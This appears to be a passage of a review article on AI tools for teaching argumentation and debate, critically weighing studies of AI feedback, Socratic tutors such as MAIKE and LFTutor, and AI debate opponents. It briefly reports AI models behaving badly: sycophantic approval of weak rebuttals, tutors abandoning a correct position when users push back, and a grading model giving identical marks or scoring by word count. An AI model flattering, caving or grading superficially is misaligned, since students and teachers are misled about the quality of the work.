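That rebuttal would be good enough for 12-year-olds. But 17-year-olds will soon be in lecture halls and offices where nobody takes their phones away, and Ana may notice that her answer is weaker for them. She could then limit the ban to pupils under 16 and explain why. If Ben later asked why she chose 16, she could tell him, because she would have worked out the reason while writing.

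Rebutting a criticism isn't always better than accepting it. Ana was right to accept the suggested medical exception, and a student who rebuts everything may simply be showing myside bias. Students can practise telling good objections from weak ones with the University of New Mexico's *Argument Audit*, a 30-minute class exercise. They bring a thesis paragraph, use a chatbot to generate objections, and decide which are generic and which expose a real weakness. They still need someone to tell them whether they decided well, and the chatbot is a poor choice because a sycophantic model will tend to approve of a weak rebuttal.

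### Judging the draft before reading the criticism

*Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) tested whether it matters how much of the judging students do themselves. The experiment randomly assigned 48 first-year science classes at four universities to four kinds of feedback, and the final sample had 1,176 students. Over ten weeks, the students completed three rounds of drafting a scientific argument, getting comments and revising. The AI comments came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 that pointed out weaknesses and suggested changes but did not rewrite the text.

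About two weeks after the last round, everyone wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision, without AI or the internet. Graders scored all the work from 4 to 16 on its claim, evidence, reasoning, and treatment of limitations or alternative explanations.

| What students did between draft and revision | Average gain from draft to revision | Average score on the later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
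| Read comments from two classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| Read AI comments | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Assessed their own draft, then read AI comments | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Assessed their own draft, read classmates' and AI comments, and wrote a memo on what they accepted, changed or rejected | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Students who went straight to the AI comments improved their drafts more than those with classmates' comments, but did no better on the later test and perhaps slightly worse. This is a milder version of the result from the Turkish mathematics experiment. Students who first assessed their own drafts did better on the later test than both groups, with effect sizes of 0.39 and 0.48 compared with those who went straight to the AI comments, and 0.27 and 0.36 compared with those who had classmates' comments.

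These are small to medium effects from a large randomised experiment with an appropriate test. They suggest that a student should identify the flaws in her essay before asking a model. Ana, for example, might write down that her essay about phones ignores older pupils, then check whether the model's feedback includes the same criticism.

The evidence for making students defend their choices is weaker. The group that wrote memos did not reliably outscore the group that only assessed its drafts and read AI comments. Students in the other three groups also wrote a short note naming a suggestion they had accepted, changed or rejected, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the memo.

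Ates also acknowledges that the groups that assessed their own drafts had more to do, so some of their advantage may come from extra time on the task. As in Leben's course, every group got some kind of feedback, so the experiment can rank kinds of feedback but can't measure how much students would have gained from ten weeks of writing alone.

### Writing against a model's essay

In the Carnegie Mellon exercise, the student defends a position and the model attacks it. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise with the roles reversed, in a master's course on text mining at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. Each of the 36 students picked one of four statements, for example that humans are born with an innate capacity for language, or that a statistically non-significant result indicates "no difference".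 They had a model of their choice write an argument for the statement, then had six days to write a counterargument of at least 300 words, with academic references and without AI.

Two classmates, the teacher (who was one of the researchers) and six language models scored each counterargument from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The teacher's scores averaged 4.3 for logic and 4.9 for staying on topic, and the classmates' averages were close. Adewumi and colleagues conclude that the exercise promotes critical thinking because the counterarguments were logical.

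Good marks on one assignment show that the students could argue logically, but not that the assignment taught them to. Master's students may well have been able to do so already, and the study had no earlier essay or other group to compare them with. At least one of the statements was also easy to argue against, since statisticians have long warned against reading a non-significant result as proof of no difference.

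The writing study with Copilot included a small test of whether criticising a text helps the critic. One Copilot group also wrote comments on two sample papers, and its essays improved no more than those of students who only received comments. But two papers is very little practice, and commenting on a paper takes less work than writing 300 words against it.

A teacher who set such counterarguments all semester would have a lot to mark. Adewumi and colleagues conclude that models can do the marking, but the models they tested agreed only weakly with the teacher. Five of the six scored 0.33 for agreement and the sixth scored 0.17, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

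All three versions of ChatGPT also had whole-number averages for logic, style and correctness, across all 35 essays and within the two topics that the paper breaks out. This almost certainly means that each version gave every essay the same mark for these qualities. According to its comments, one version based the content score on word count and used neutral default values where a judgement needed a human reader. Neither identical marks nor marks based on word count can separate a good rebuttal from a bad one.

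The analysis excluded the thirty-sixth submission because AI had written most or all of it. The teacher recognized this from experience, and the student admitted it. Two popular AI-detection tools were little help because their estimates for the same essay differed by 26 percentage points on average. Having students write some of their answers in class would help a teacher know that they are answering objections themselves, since a chatbot can write the rebuttal as easily as the criticism.

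## Tutors that question students' arguments without writing for them

A Socratic tutor asks questions and withholds answers, so students have no suggested wording to paste in. The method is named after Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues questions people about their beliefs until they contradict themselves.

A critic might tell Ana that banning phones all day stops pupils from learning self-control. A Socratic tutor might instead ask what she is assuming about pupils once they leave school, so she would have to think of both the objection and the answer herself. But she could get stuck if she doesn't see the point of the question.

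*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes MAIKE, a Socratic tutor that helps secondary-school students revise short argumentative essays. The paper bases its case for questions partly on a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which people spotted flawed statements more accurately when an AI phrased its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw. That experiment used single statements, whereas questioning an essay takes longer.

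### One claim through MAIKE

MAIKE puts a chat window beside an essay editor. It runs on Ministral 3 8B, a small model that a school or university could host itself. Favero and colleagues illustrate how they intend it to work with an invented student, who writes that AI makes learning easier because it gives answers quickly, and that getting the right answer means we have learned.

MAIKE begins with a diagnosis that the student never sees. The model labels the essay's main position, the claims that support it, the premises behind those claims, and any reasoning from an opposing viewpoint. It marks each part as strong or weak, notes what is missing, and picks out the two weakest parts. It also rates the whole essay as weak, fair or strong on its logic, its persuasiveness, and its "dialectical reasonableness", or how fairly it deals with other positions. In the example, the sentence about right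 answers is one of the two weakest parts.

MAIKE uses the diagnosis to produce eight questions. Some refer to a weak passage, and others concern the essay's overall logic, persuasiveness or treatment of other views. The model then judges the questions and chooses one, giving priority to those that target a weakness in the diagnosis and that the student can answer without research. Here it chooses a question about how getting the right answer shows that you have learned.

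That question opens Think mode. The student replies that a right answer may only show that they copied it. MAIKE then updates its notes on what the student seems to understand, which issues are still open, and whether the student needs support, an explanation or a nudge back to the topic. It drafts three replies and sends the one that best builds on what the student just wrote. A reply may contain one question, and MAIKE is instructed not to give answers, sample arguments or essay text. It can ask what the student means, what they are assuming, how they know, whose viewpoint they are taking, what would follow if they were right, or whether the question is a good one.

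MAIKE next asks what would show learning that goes beyond copying. The student suggests explaining why the answer works and solving a similar problem without AI, then presses a button to move to Write mode, which MAIKE otherwise starts by itself after five exchanges. There, it asks how the student will change the claim. The student keeps the point about speed, drops the sentence about right answers, and writes that people have learned something when they can explain it and use it on their own.

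MAIKE then takes another of its eight questions and returns to Think mode. The student can resubmit the essay at any time, and MAIKE then compares the new draft with the old one in light of the conversation, makes a new diagnosis and produces eight new questions.

Favero and colleagues link discussion to revision because students often ignore feedback. They cite an analysis of logs from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom changed nothing after getting AI comments. The invented student has narrowed a claim and could explain why, as Ana could when she limited her phone ban to pupils under 16.

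However, MAIKE found the weak sentence for the student, since asking about a sentence strongly hints that something is wrong with it. The student therefore practises repairing an argument more than finding its faults. In Ates's experiment, students who first assessed their own drafts gained more, partly, according to Ates, because they used the feedback more and managed their revisions more deliberately. MAIKE could similarly ask students to name their weakest claim before it chooses a question.

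Favero and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden diagnosis also creates a risk. If the model wrongly labels a good claim as weak, MAIKE will question the student about a problem that doesn't exist, and the student can't see the diagnosis to check it. Hugenroth et al. (2026) designed a similar tool, Critical Inker, that can give visual feedback on an essay's argument as well as ask questions about it. Visible feedback would make the model's mistakes easier to catch, but it would also tell students where the problems are.

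### An hour with MAIKE in four schools

In June and July 2026, Favero and colleagues tried MAIKE with 65 students, with an average age of 17, at four Swiss secondary schools. The students were taking Theory of Knowledge, a course about how people come to know things. They wrote in English, a second language for nearly all of them, on whether using AI changes what it means to learn. They spent about 30 minutes writing alone and about an hour revising with a chatbot.

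Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to MAIKE or to a control chatbot with the same underlying model, screen, buttons, and Think and Write modes. The control chatbot also had instructions not to supply answers or essay text, but it worked from a single prompt, without MAIKE's diagnosis, pool of questions, notes on the student or review of revisions. Because the two chatbots were so similar, the study tests whether these added components help, but provides little evidence on whether a Socratic tutor is better than an ordinary chatbot or no chatbot.

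Two schoolteachers marked the first and final drafts without knowing which was which or which chatbot the student had used. They gave each draft 0, 1 or 2 for five qualities. The researchers dropped two of these, evidence and dialectical reasonableness, because the teachers agreed on them no better than chance in a sample both had marked. Losing dialectical reasonableness seriously limits what the study can show about debate, because it was the quality closest to dialectical reasoning. On the remaining three, logic, persuasiveness and rebuttal, the teachers agreed only moderately at best.

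The analysis left out three students who had barely attempted the task. Of the remaining students, 12 of 30 with MAIKE (40%) and 13 of 32 with the control chatbot (41%) improved their total score, so MAIKE had no advantage. On logic alone, 34% of the control group improved, compared with 17% of the MAIKE group.

No student's total score fell with MAIKE, while three students' scores fell in the control group. Favero and colleagues suggest that questions tied to a diagnosed weakness might protect students from harmful edits, but the difference in declines is weak evidence for this. If MAIKE made no difference, all three declines would land in the control group by chance about 13% of the time.

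The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With about 30 students in each group, it was likely to detect only an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger, and few classroom tools achieve that in an hour.

The conversations differed more than the essays did. The researchers classified students' messages as "idea-level" if they dealt with the argument, for instance by giving a reason, an example or a counterpoint, and "surface-level" if they were about wording, grammar or where to put something, or asked for feedback. Idea-level messages made up 56% of the total with MAIKE and 44% with the control chatbot, though the two groups sent about the same number of messages overall.

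This difference was statistically reliable when the researchers compared each student's own share of idea-level messages, but not after they corrected for making three such comparisons. A message also counted as idea-level when a student took up an idea from the chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many ideas students had by themselves.

Students with MAIKE also continued the discussion more often after an edit. They ended that round 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the control group. In surveys afterwards, the two groups rated the experience about equally. Favero and colleagues take this as a sign that a tool can make students reason without becoming unpleasant to use. But the control chatbot withheld answers too, so the ratings don't show that students would like MAIKE as much as a chatbot that gives them answers.

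### Discussing an idea and then changing the essay

For each student, Favero and colleagues counted how often a message about an idea came before an edit that changed the essay's content. Among students with MAIKE, those with higher counts tended to gain more marks. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the control group it was -0.14.

This is a correlation because students chose whether to discuss ideas before editing. A student who cared more about the essay might have discussed it more thoroughly, revised it more carefully and gained more marks, even if the discussion didn't help. The count also doesn't depend on whether the edit used the idea discussed. A student could discuss copying, ask MAIKE to simplify a question and then add an unrelated example, and this would still count as a pair.

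Still, effort alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. If keen students simply did more of everything, those who sent more messages about ideas or made more substantive edits should have gained more. In the MAIKE group, neither count went with higher gains (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.08). Only the combination did, which fits the researchers' view that reflection helps when it leads to a change in the text.

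However, Favero and colleagues tested 13 such measures on about 30 students per group, and with that many measures, one or two can look impressive by chance. They call the result exploratory and propose a larger study that varies only how much the tutor helps students connect discussion to revision.

In the same analysis, MAIKE's clearest effect was to raise the share of messages about ideas, but students with a higher share did not gain more marks (the correlation was -0.03). People who design tutors may find it easier to get students to talk about their arguments than to raise their marks.

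The experiment included no test without AI. Favero and colleagues say that they did not measure lasting learning or independent critical thinking, and that finding out whether MAIKE teaches anything would require repeated sessions and later writing without AI.

### Socratic tutors against other kinds of help

MAIKE's competitor already withheld answers. Other researchers compared Socratic tutors with more ordinary alternatives, and most of them found a benefit.

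In *AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots*, Namaziandost and Teng (2026) randomly assigned 90 male learners of English at language institutes in Iran to a Socratic chatbot, a generic chatbot or no AI. The Socratic group gained more than the other two in critical thinking, argumentation and "epistemic beliefs" (views about what knowledge is and how people acquire it). In focus groups, learners said they were challenged more and picked up more advanced ways of arguing.

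This is the comparison that matters most to a teacher whose students already use ChatGPT. Its result doesn't necessarily contradict MAIKE's. A generic chatbot presumably answers when a learner asks for an argument, while MAIKE's control chatbot had instructions to refuse. The benefit might come mostly from refusing to supply the argument, in which case a sophisticated diagnosis would add little. No study has tested this directly, and the two studies differ in many other ways, including the students' ages and how the researchers measured argument.

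*Non-Generative AI Socratic Support in EFL Argumentative Writing* (Wang, 2026) studied 103 first-year students of English as a foreign language (EFL) at a university in Taiwan over eight weeks. Two classes with a total of 65 students revised their essays with a Socratic assistant that could only ask questions. A third class of 38 got the usual feedback from classmates and the teacher. The classes with the assistant ended up better at supplying evidence and responding to counterarguments, after adjusting for how well students wrote at the start.

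The groups did not differ in "stance", which here means how well students set out a position in their essays. Some studies of Socratic chatbots that discuss political issues instead measure whether people change their minds. The lack of a difference between the groups is unsurprising, since most university students can already say which side they are on. Students who used the assistant did better at the harder tasks of supporting their position and dealing with the other side.

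Wang's assistant asked questions that a teacher had scripted in advance, whereas MAIKE generates them from each essay. A fixed set of questions might be enough, since "What would someone who disagrees with you say?" is a good question to ask about nearly any essay, and that is encouraging for schools with little money. The paper reflection sheets in Kuhn and Crowell's programme worked similarly. But Wang compared whole classes, and only one went without the assistant, so a difference between classes or teachers could explain the result. Students sometimes relied on the prompts, and Wang recommends withdrawing them gradually and also teaching argument directly.

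*Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms*, a trial with 90 tenth-grade students, used ChatGPT's Study Mode, which anyone can try. OpenAI launched it in July 2025 in response to worries that students were relying on AI for answers. According to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT 'study mode' feature aims to encourage critical thinking* (2025), it combines Socratic questions with hints and prompts for reflection.

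The trial randomly assigned students to a control group, to argument-driven inquiry, or to argument-driven inquiry with help from Study Mode. In argument-driven inquiry, a way of teaching science, students investigate a question and then defend a conclusion from their evidence. The students who used Study Mode gained more in scientific argument and critical thinking than both other groups, and felt more engaged and more confident in their ability.

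Both inquiry groups had the same kind of lessons, so the gain over the inquiry-only group probably comes from adding Study Mode. But the trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show that the questions produced the gain rather than hints or extra explanations. The trial also found no reliable gain in metacognitive self-regulation (planning and checking one's own thinking), which students will need once they stop using Study Mode. With so few students, though, it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

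Study Mode is also less strict than MAIKE. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces*, a reviewer asked it a calculus question and got about two pages of dense text, though it worked better after a request to slow down. The biggest problems came when the reviewer asked for help with an argument essay. A tool that suits a guided science lesson may do much worse when a student uses it alone to write an essay.

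### Students who want an answer

The least encouraging result comes from *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi's randomised experiment in secondary schools, which compared a GPT-4 tutor that asked Socratic questions with one that helped directly. *When AI only asks* (Westbye, Eriksen and Blikstad-Balas, 2026) reports that pupils interacted more often with the Socratic tutor but tended to find it less helpful, and learned no more from it. Many were frustrated that it kept asking questions. Like the students Yan described, these pupils preferred a tool that gave them what they wanted.

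Pupils reacted differently to the same tutor in a study by Westbye and colleagues, who analysed 201 questions and replies between 17 Norwegian lower-secondary pupils and a GPT-4 chatbot. The pupils were preparing to write about their hometown, and the chatbot asked them one question at a time and refused to write anything for them. Some pupils answered steadily and in detail, others steered the conversation towards what they wanted to discuss, and some gave minimal replies or resisted repeatedly.

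Questions about memories and what pupils could see or hear often drew out more detail, while questions asking them to reflect worked mainly when they built on something concrete. The pupils were describing a town rather than arguing, but the same plausibly applies to arguments. A question about one pupil on one school day would probably help Ana more than one about the nature of self-control.

A tutor's questions can also add ideas to a student's work. Westbye and colleagues describe a study by Strømman and Knutsen in which a questioning chatbot called Sokrates helped Norwegian fifth-graders write stories. The chatbot began introducing characters and events that the children had not planned, and one child objected, "It is my story, not yours!" Musi and colleagues' Eclectic parrot did much the same when its question gave the child a better argument for a new phone. MAIKE's rules forbid sample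 arguments, but no rule can fully prevent a tutor's questions from hinting at them.

### LFTutor and logical fallacies

MAIKE works on an argument the student has written, whereas LFTutor works on somebody else's bad argument. Researchers at ETH Zurich built LFTutor to help people recognise fallacies, which are flawed but persuasive patterns of reasoning (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*). The person defends a fallacious statement, and the tutor tries to help them see what is wrong with it.

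In Shi and colleagues' example, someone argues that a candidate is unsuitable because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. LFTutor analyses such arguments with a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which separates the claim and the evidence from the hidden assumption connecting them. Here the assumption is that a friend's misconduct shows something about the candidate. That is the weak point, so the tutor would ask how the friend's conduct had affected the candidate's work.

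After each message, LFTutor checks whether the person has raised a new disagreement or is repeating an old one. If the point is old, it asks for a new reason. Otherwise it works out what the reply needs and chooses a single response:

- If the person asks what is wrong with the statement, it explains the flaw.
- If they give no evidence, it asks for some.
- If nothing connects their evidence to their claim, it questions the assumption.
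- If the argument is complete but flawed, it refutes it.

LFTutor prioritizes the options in that order, so it gets the person to lay out an argument before attacking it. Another call to the model checks that the reply does what it should. Unlike MAIKE, LFTutor explains and refutes as well as asking questions, so it is only partly Socratic.

### Eight ways for a tutor to fail

Shi and colleagues had no standard test for tutors of this kind, so they wrote one after studying conversations that GPT-4o had simulated and reading research on teaching and argument. The test has eight criteria, each naming a fault, and a conversation passes a criterion if the tutor avoids that fault.

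The criterion "Stance Change" measures whether the tutor abandons its position that the statement is flawed, not whether the student changes their mind. Language models often give way when users push back in open debate, and a tutor that concedes that a fallacy is sound teaches the student something false.

In the main test, GPT-4o played both the tutors and the student, who believed a fallacious statement from a US presidential debate. Each tutor had 1,000 conversations, which another model, QwQ-32B, marked as passing or failing. The basic tutor was told only to act as an educator and convince the student. A second version was also given descriptions of the faults and told to avoid them. The table shows the percentage of conversations that passed.

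| Criterion | The fault | Basic tutor | Basic tutor with warnings | LFTutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Wanders off the subject of the fallacy | 69.3 | 74.0 | 84.6 |
| Stance Change | Gives up its own position | 8.7 | 48.1 | 87.9 |
| Repetition | Repeats what the student said and adds nothing | 13.0 | 42.5 | 78.3 |
| Lack of Refutation | Doesn't challenge the student | 54.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
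| Lack of Evidence Inquiry | Doesn't ask for evidence | 11.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| Strategy Fixation | Relies on one approach | 43.4 | 63.0 | 91.2 |
| Unexplained LF Terms | Names a logical fallacy without explaining it | 49.2 | 27.6 | 95.0 |
| Passive Guidance | Follows the student and gives no clear direction | 4.4 | 41.5 | 43.6 |

The basic tutor held its position in only 8.7% of conversations. Warnings raised this to 48.1%, and LFTutor reached 87.9%. Warnings were enough to make the tutor challenge students and ask for evidence, but in long conversations it gradually let the student take control. LFTutor's advantage seems to come partly from using one kind of response per message. When the researchers let it combine several kinds, only 61% of conversations passed on Stance Change.

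The model that did the marking was at least 80% accurate on each criterion when the researchers checked it. Errors at that rate couldn't produce a gap of 79 points, but the two-point gap between LFTutor and the warned tutor on Passive Guidance is too small to show a difference. LFTutor did worse with simulated students instructed to provoke the faults. It stayed on topic in only 38% of conversations with a student who kept changing the subject, although it still passed Stance Change 84% of the time.

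In Shi and colleagues' test, a tutor should hold firm because the researchers chose statements that contain a fallacy. A tutor discussing free buses should sometimes give way, since Ben may be right about full buses. The test would be a poor guide to building an opponent for an open question, where the tutor should show students how to concede a good point.

### Twenty people argue with LFTutor

Shi and colleagues then recruited 20 people to argue with both LFTutor and the basic tutor, in random order, for five to ten rounds each. Participants discussed two fallacious statements that they had judged to be logically valid. Afterwards they rated each tutor on the same eight faults, from 1 (noticed at every turn) to 5 (never noticed), and rated how helpful it was for understanding fallacies.

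LFTutor scored reliably higher than the basic tutor on every measure except Repetition. It averaged 3.10 for Stance Change, compared with 1.75 for the basic tutor, and 4.15 for helpfulness, compared with 3.35. Six participants noticed that the basic tutor was easy to persuade, and ten said that LFTutor stayed more focused.

These ratings are less favorable than the simulation results. LFTutor passed Stance Change in 88% of simulated conversations, but people's average rating was only slightly above the middle of the scale, so they did see it shift its stance. It passed Strategy Fixation in 91% of simulated conversations, but people gave it 2.15, which means it often seemed to them to be using the same approach. Pass rates and ratings aren't strictly comparable, and the people also argued differently from the simulated students. They offered counterexamples, appealed to emotion and complained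 that the tutor's scenarios were too ideal, while GPT-4o defended the statements in an orderly and repetitive way. A tutor's success with simulated students may therefore not carry over to people.

Shi and colleagues conclude that LFTutor is an effective way to teach people about misinformation. Their experiment shows that LFTutor behaves more like a good tutor than the basic version does, and that people find it more helpful. The experiment doesn't show that anyone learned to recognise a fallacy, because nobody tested the participants on new statements afterwards.

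Such a test would have to include sound arguments as well as fallacious ones. Otherwise, someone who had learned only to be suspicious could get full marks by calling everything a fallacy. Debaters also need to recognise when an opponent's argument is good.

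## AI debate coaches and practice opponents

LFTutor works through one bad argument at a time, but a debater has to prepare a whole case, present it aloud, hear her opponent's speech once and answer it within minutes. Human coaches teach this by setting practice rounds and commenting afterwards. Developers now offer language models that can argue the other side or comment on a student's case before a debate. The teams in Shenzhen had ChatGPT supply points during the debate, whereas students who practise with an AI coach or opponent must eventually debate without it.

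Most studies of these tools are small, and several measured how confident students felt, not how well they argued.

### A practice round with PolyDebate

*PolyDebate* (Yin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one learner practises spoken English debate against one AI opponent, in a 3D game or a web browser. For example, the system might assign the learner to argue for the motion that the city should make public transport free. The round has four stages: an opening speech that sets out the case, cross-examination, rebuttal and a closing speech.

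Before each stage, the system gives Ana a "skill card" that names a technique, such as "Chain of Reasoning" or "Address Opponent". She can also spend coins on props that help her or give her an advantage. Then she speaks, and the system transcribes her words and records her voice and image.

The opponent runs on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its prompt contains the motion, the two sides, the current stage, the earlier speeches, Ana's latest speech and its own skill card. This lets it attack what Ana has just said about low wages instead of giving a standard speech against free buses. It probes her case in cross-examination and attacks the weak points in rebuttal. A talking avatar delivers the reply. The opponent plays from the same deck of cards as Ana, so she also sees the techniques in use.

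The system then scores Ana's turn with a rubric from an English course at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Analysis and persuasiveness count for 30% each, clarity for 25% and appropriateness for 15%. The system converts the score into coins, which decide the winner. Answering the opponent is part of analysis, so a fluent and lively speaker could earn most of the coins without addressing the objection about lost fares.

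Yin and colleagues tested PolyDebate's opponent on 100 moments from real public debates. The opponent, a generic chatbot and a version that knew only the stage of the debate each wrote the next reply, and another model rated the replies from 1 to 5. PolyDebate's opponent averaged 4.0, compared with 3.1 for the chatbot and 3.6 for the stage-only version. Most of its lead came from demonstrating the techniques on the skill cards. It scored 3.9 on facts and logic, and the other two scored 3.8, so it was hardly a stronger arguer. Ten students tried the system and liked it, but Yin and colleagues left it to later classroom studies to test whether people debate better after using it.

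### Building a case first and refining it with AI

*AI as a debate coach* (Huang, 2026) gives the fullest account of AI coaching in a classroom. The 48 students were second-year veterinary science or environmental engineering majors taking an English course at a university in central Taiwan. Most had intermediate English and had never debated in any language, though they had used chatbots for coursework.

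The students formed teams of four and chose a motion from their own field, such as that nuclear power is the best option for producing energy. For four weeks they worked without AI, guided by a planner from the instructor. They researched the motion, built arguments, planned rebuttals, and drafted and practised their speeches.

For the next four weeks, the students repeated the same steps with three AI tools. Perplexity, a search engine that answers questions and links to its sources, helped them find evidence. ChatGPT polished their English, marked pauses in their scripts and asked challenging questions. Mizou, a platform for building custom chatbots, gave feedback suited to each speaker's role and let students practise rebuttals. Students had to build their own arguments before using the tools, which fits Ates's finding that students gain more from AI comments if they assess their own drafts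 first.

Huang asked students to rate 13 statements from 1 to 5 to measure their self-efficacy, or how strongly they believed they could do a task. They did this at the start, after the weeks without AI, and after the weeks with it.

| Confidence in | Start | After four weeks without AI | After four more weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debating skills | 2.56 | 3.03 | 4.02 |
| Use of English | 2.62 | 3.30 | 3.95 |
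| Teamwork | 3.57 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 2.82 | 3.35 | 4.01 |

Overall confidence rose by 0.53 in the phase without AI and by another 0.66 in the phase with it. Huang writes at the start of the paper that the two phases isolate the effect of the AI tools, but concedes at the end that the design makes it hard to separate this effect from that of practice.

The concession is right. Every student worked without AI first and with AI second, so by week eight they had also had four more weeks of practice on the same motion and speeches. Students would probably feel more confident about a speech after eight weeks of rehearsal than after four, with or without AI. If confidence had kept rising at its earlier pace, AI would account for only 0.13 of the 0.66. We don't know whether it would have, because no group continued without AI.

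The usual remedy is to have half the class do the phases in the opposite order. That would work badly here because students who started with AI could no longer build a first case alone, which is the main idea of the course. Having half the class refine their cases without AI in weeks five to eight would work better.

Students rated AI most helpful for polishing the language of their speeches (4.71 out of 5), yet their confidence in their English rose no faster with AI than without it. Their confidence in their debating skills rose twice as fast with AI. The practice rebuttals may have helped, or students may have felt more confident only because they had a finished case with plenty of evidence.

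### Why confidence is not skill

A student who agrees more strongly that she can rebut an argument may have become better at rebutting, or she may have a better script or be thinking of what she can do with ChatGPT open. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would help her in a debate without a laptop. She may also overestimate what she has learned with AI, as the Turkish mathematics students did.

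Confidence matters in a second language because a student who is afraid to speak gets no practice. But comments from Huang's students suggest that confidence could rise while students did less of the thinking. One student admitted to growing lazy and understanding the motion less well because the tools did so much of the work. Only about 60% agreed that the final speech still felt like their own work. The team debating nuclear power found two specific environmental problems in its own research, radioactive pollution and residual heat, while the AI offered the vaguer point that nuclear power is "not a completely clean energy source".

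More encouragingly, one student said that ChatGPT's challenges made them think more deeply, and teams tended to keep their own arguments and use AI to support them. Huang cites an earlier study in which students used only about a fifth of a chatbot's ideas in their final debates. Those students seem to have been selecting ideas more than offloading their thinking, although choosing good ideas is a different skill from coming up with them.

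Students found AI least helpful for practising delivery, the part most like facing an opponent. It replied so fluently that some had little time to think of an answer, and practising with it did not reduce stage fright.

*Debate Guru* (Nadan, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) also measured little besides confidence. The paper tested a platform of the same name that generates sample arguments, rebuts students' points and gives feedback on their speeches. Two of its four authors work for the company behind the platform, so they were evaluating their own product. The test lasted two weeks and involved 25 students at each of two schools. One school used the platform in a summer English course to argue about Chekhov's story *The Bet*, and the other taught the platform's full ten-lesson course to eighth-graders.

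Students rated 16 statements about themselves from 1 to 7, before and after. The average rating rose by 1.32 points at the first school and 2.11 at the second. These gains are about 3.5 and 5 times the spread of students' total scores, while three years of debating gave Kuhn and Crowell's students an advantage smaller than the spread of scores. Such an improvement in two weeks is hard to believe. Students probably knew what answers their teachers hoped for, and the study had no control group to show how much that alone would raise ratings.

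Part of the questionnaire asked about AI, including whether students trusted its feedback. At the second school, the score on that item rose by 2.20 points, which the researchers count as a gain. But students who trust a program more after two weeks have not necessarily become better at thinking critically, and may have become worse at it.

The interview with the first school's teacher is more informative. He noticed that usually inactive students began to answer the program's objections, and that one girl argued with it for two or three rounds. That is a benefit if it lasts, but the pilot was too short to tell. Nadan and colleagues call their results exploratory and suggest a controlled comparison with debate teaching that doesn't use AI.

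### Practising with a chatbot before debating classmates

In *Effects of chatbot-assisted in-class debates on students’ argumentation skills and task motivation* (2023), Guo, Zhong and colleagues graded the arguments of 44 undergraduates from two classes in China. Before debating their classmates, students talked to a chatbot called Argumate, which helped them find support for their position and predict the other side's arguments. These students went on to use more claims, evidence and warrants (reasons the evidence supports the claim). Their arguments were better organised and more elaborate, though not more complex in overall structure.

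The newer study has the more useful comparison because it can show whether AI adds anything to debate itself. *Enhance College Students’ Argumentation Skills and Critical Thinking through ChatGPT-assisted In-class Debates* compared 60 students who had ChatGPT-assisted debates, ordinary debates or regular lessons. The ChatGPT group wrote more and better counterarguments in essays afterwards, but the groups did not reliably differ on tests of critical thinking.

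The improvement in counterarguments is promising because neglecting the other side is the main fault debate is meant to correct. The critical-thinking result is harder to interpret because, with about 20 students in each group, the statistical tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, and scores on general critical-thinking tests rarely change that much. Neither study randomly assigned students, so existing differences between the groups could explain some of the gains.

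Teachers must also decide how much guidance to build into the chatbot. *GAI Pedagogical Agents and Teacher-Guided Prompt Use in EFL Debate Training* (Cassim and Yang, 2025) compared two ways of preparing Taiwanese university students for a Model United Nations, in which students debate as delegates of different countries. For eight weeks, 16 students practised with MUN Debate Coach, a customised version of ChatGPT that led them through a fixed sequence of steps, commented on their work and refused to write their answers. Another 16 used ordinary ChatGPT with prompts from their teacher.

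Cassim and Yang then read the chat logs and rated how fully students completed each part of the lesson. Ratings ranged from 67% to 93% for the coach and from 43% to 78% for the prompts. Students using the prompts scored lowest on revising their work after feedback. They asked for sources when prompted, but often didn't check them.

This is a sensible warning against giving students a list of prompts and leaving them to it, but part of the coach's advantage comes from how easy some of its steps were. Its highest rating was for following instructions, such as choosing a role and confirming it. The raters agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and the analysis left out 24 of the 56 students who enrolled. Cassim and Yang did not test whether students debated better, and suggest that later work look at real debates.

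Debate can also help students before they write. In *The Battle of Wits*, 47 Chinese students wrote three argumentative texts with help from a single AI agent and from a system of several agents that played roles in a debate. Their writing with the debating agents was about as good as their best work with the single agent and took much less time.

Saving time helps anyone who only needs the essay, but it could hurt learning if students do their thinking in that time. The Brazilian students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT also finished sooner, and they remembered less 45 days later.

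### A machine or a classmate as the opponent

*More Correcting or Confounding?* (Brender, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of an AI opponent with a classmate, the natural alternative. The study used an AI opponent called ArguBot for a semester in a graduate robotics course. Students answered a multiple-choice question, argued about it and answered again. ArguBot always took the opposite view, arguing from the lecture materials when a student was wrong and for a common student mistake when the student was right.

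The second half of this design is risky because a persuasive model could talk students out of correct answers. But students who argued with ArguBot after class did not reliably differ from those who argued with each other in class, either in correcting wrong answers or in keeping right ones. They did enjoy ArguBot less, and rated it well below a human partner.

That does not prove that practising in class and practising with ArguBot are equal. Participation was voluntary, with 85 students in class and 68 using ArguBot, and the study could easily have missed a small difference. Still, the result is somewhat reassuring for teachers who can't arrange enough practice between classmates. But students who dislike their practice partner may stop practising, and a semester of voluntary participation is a fair picture of ordinary use.

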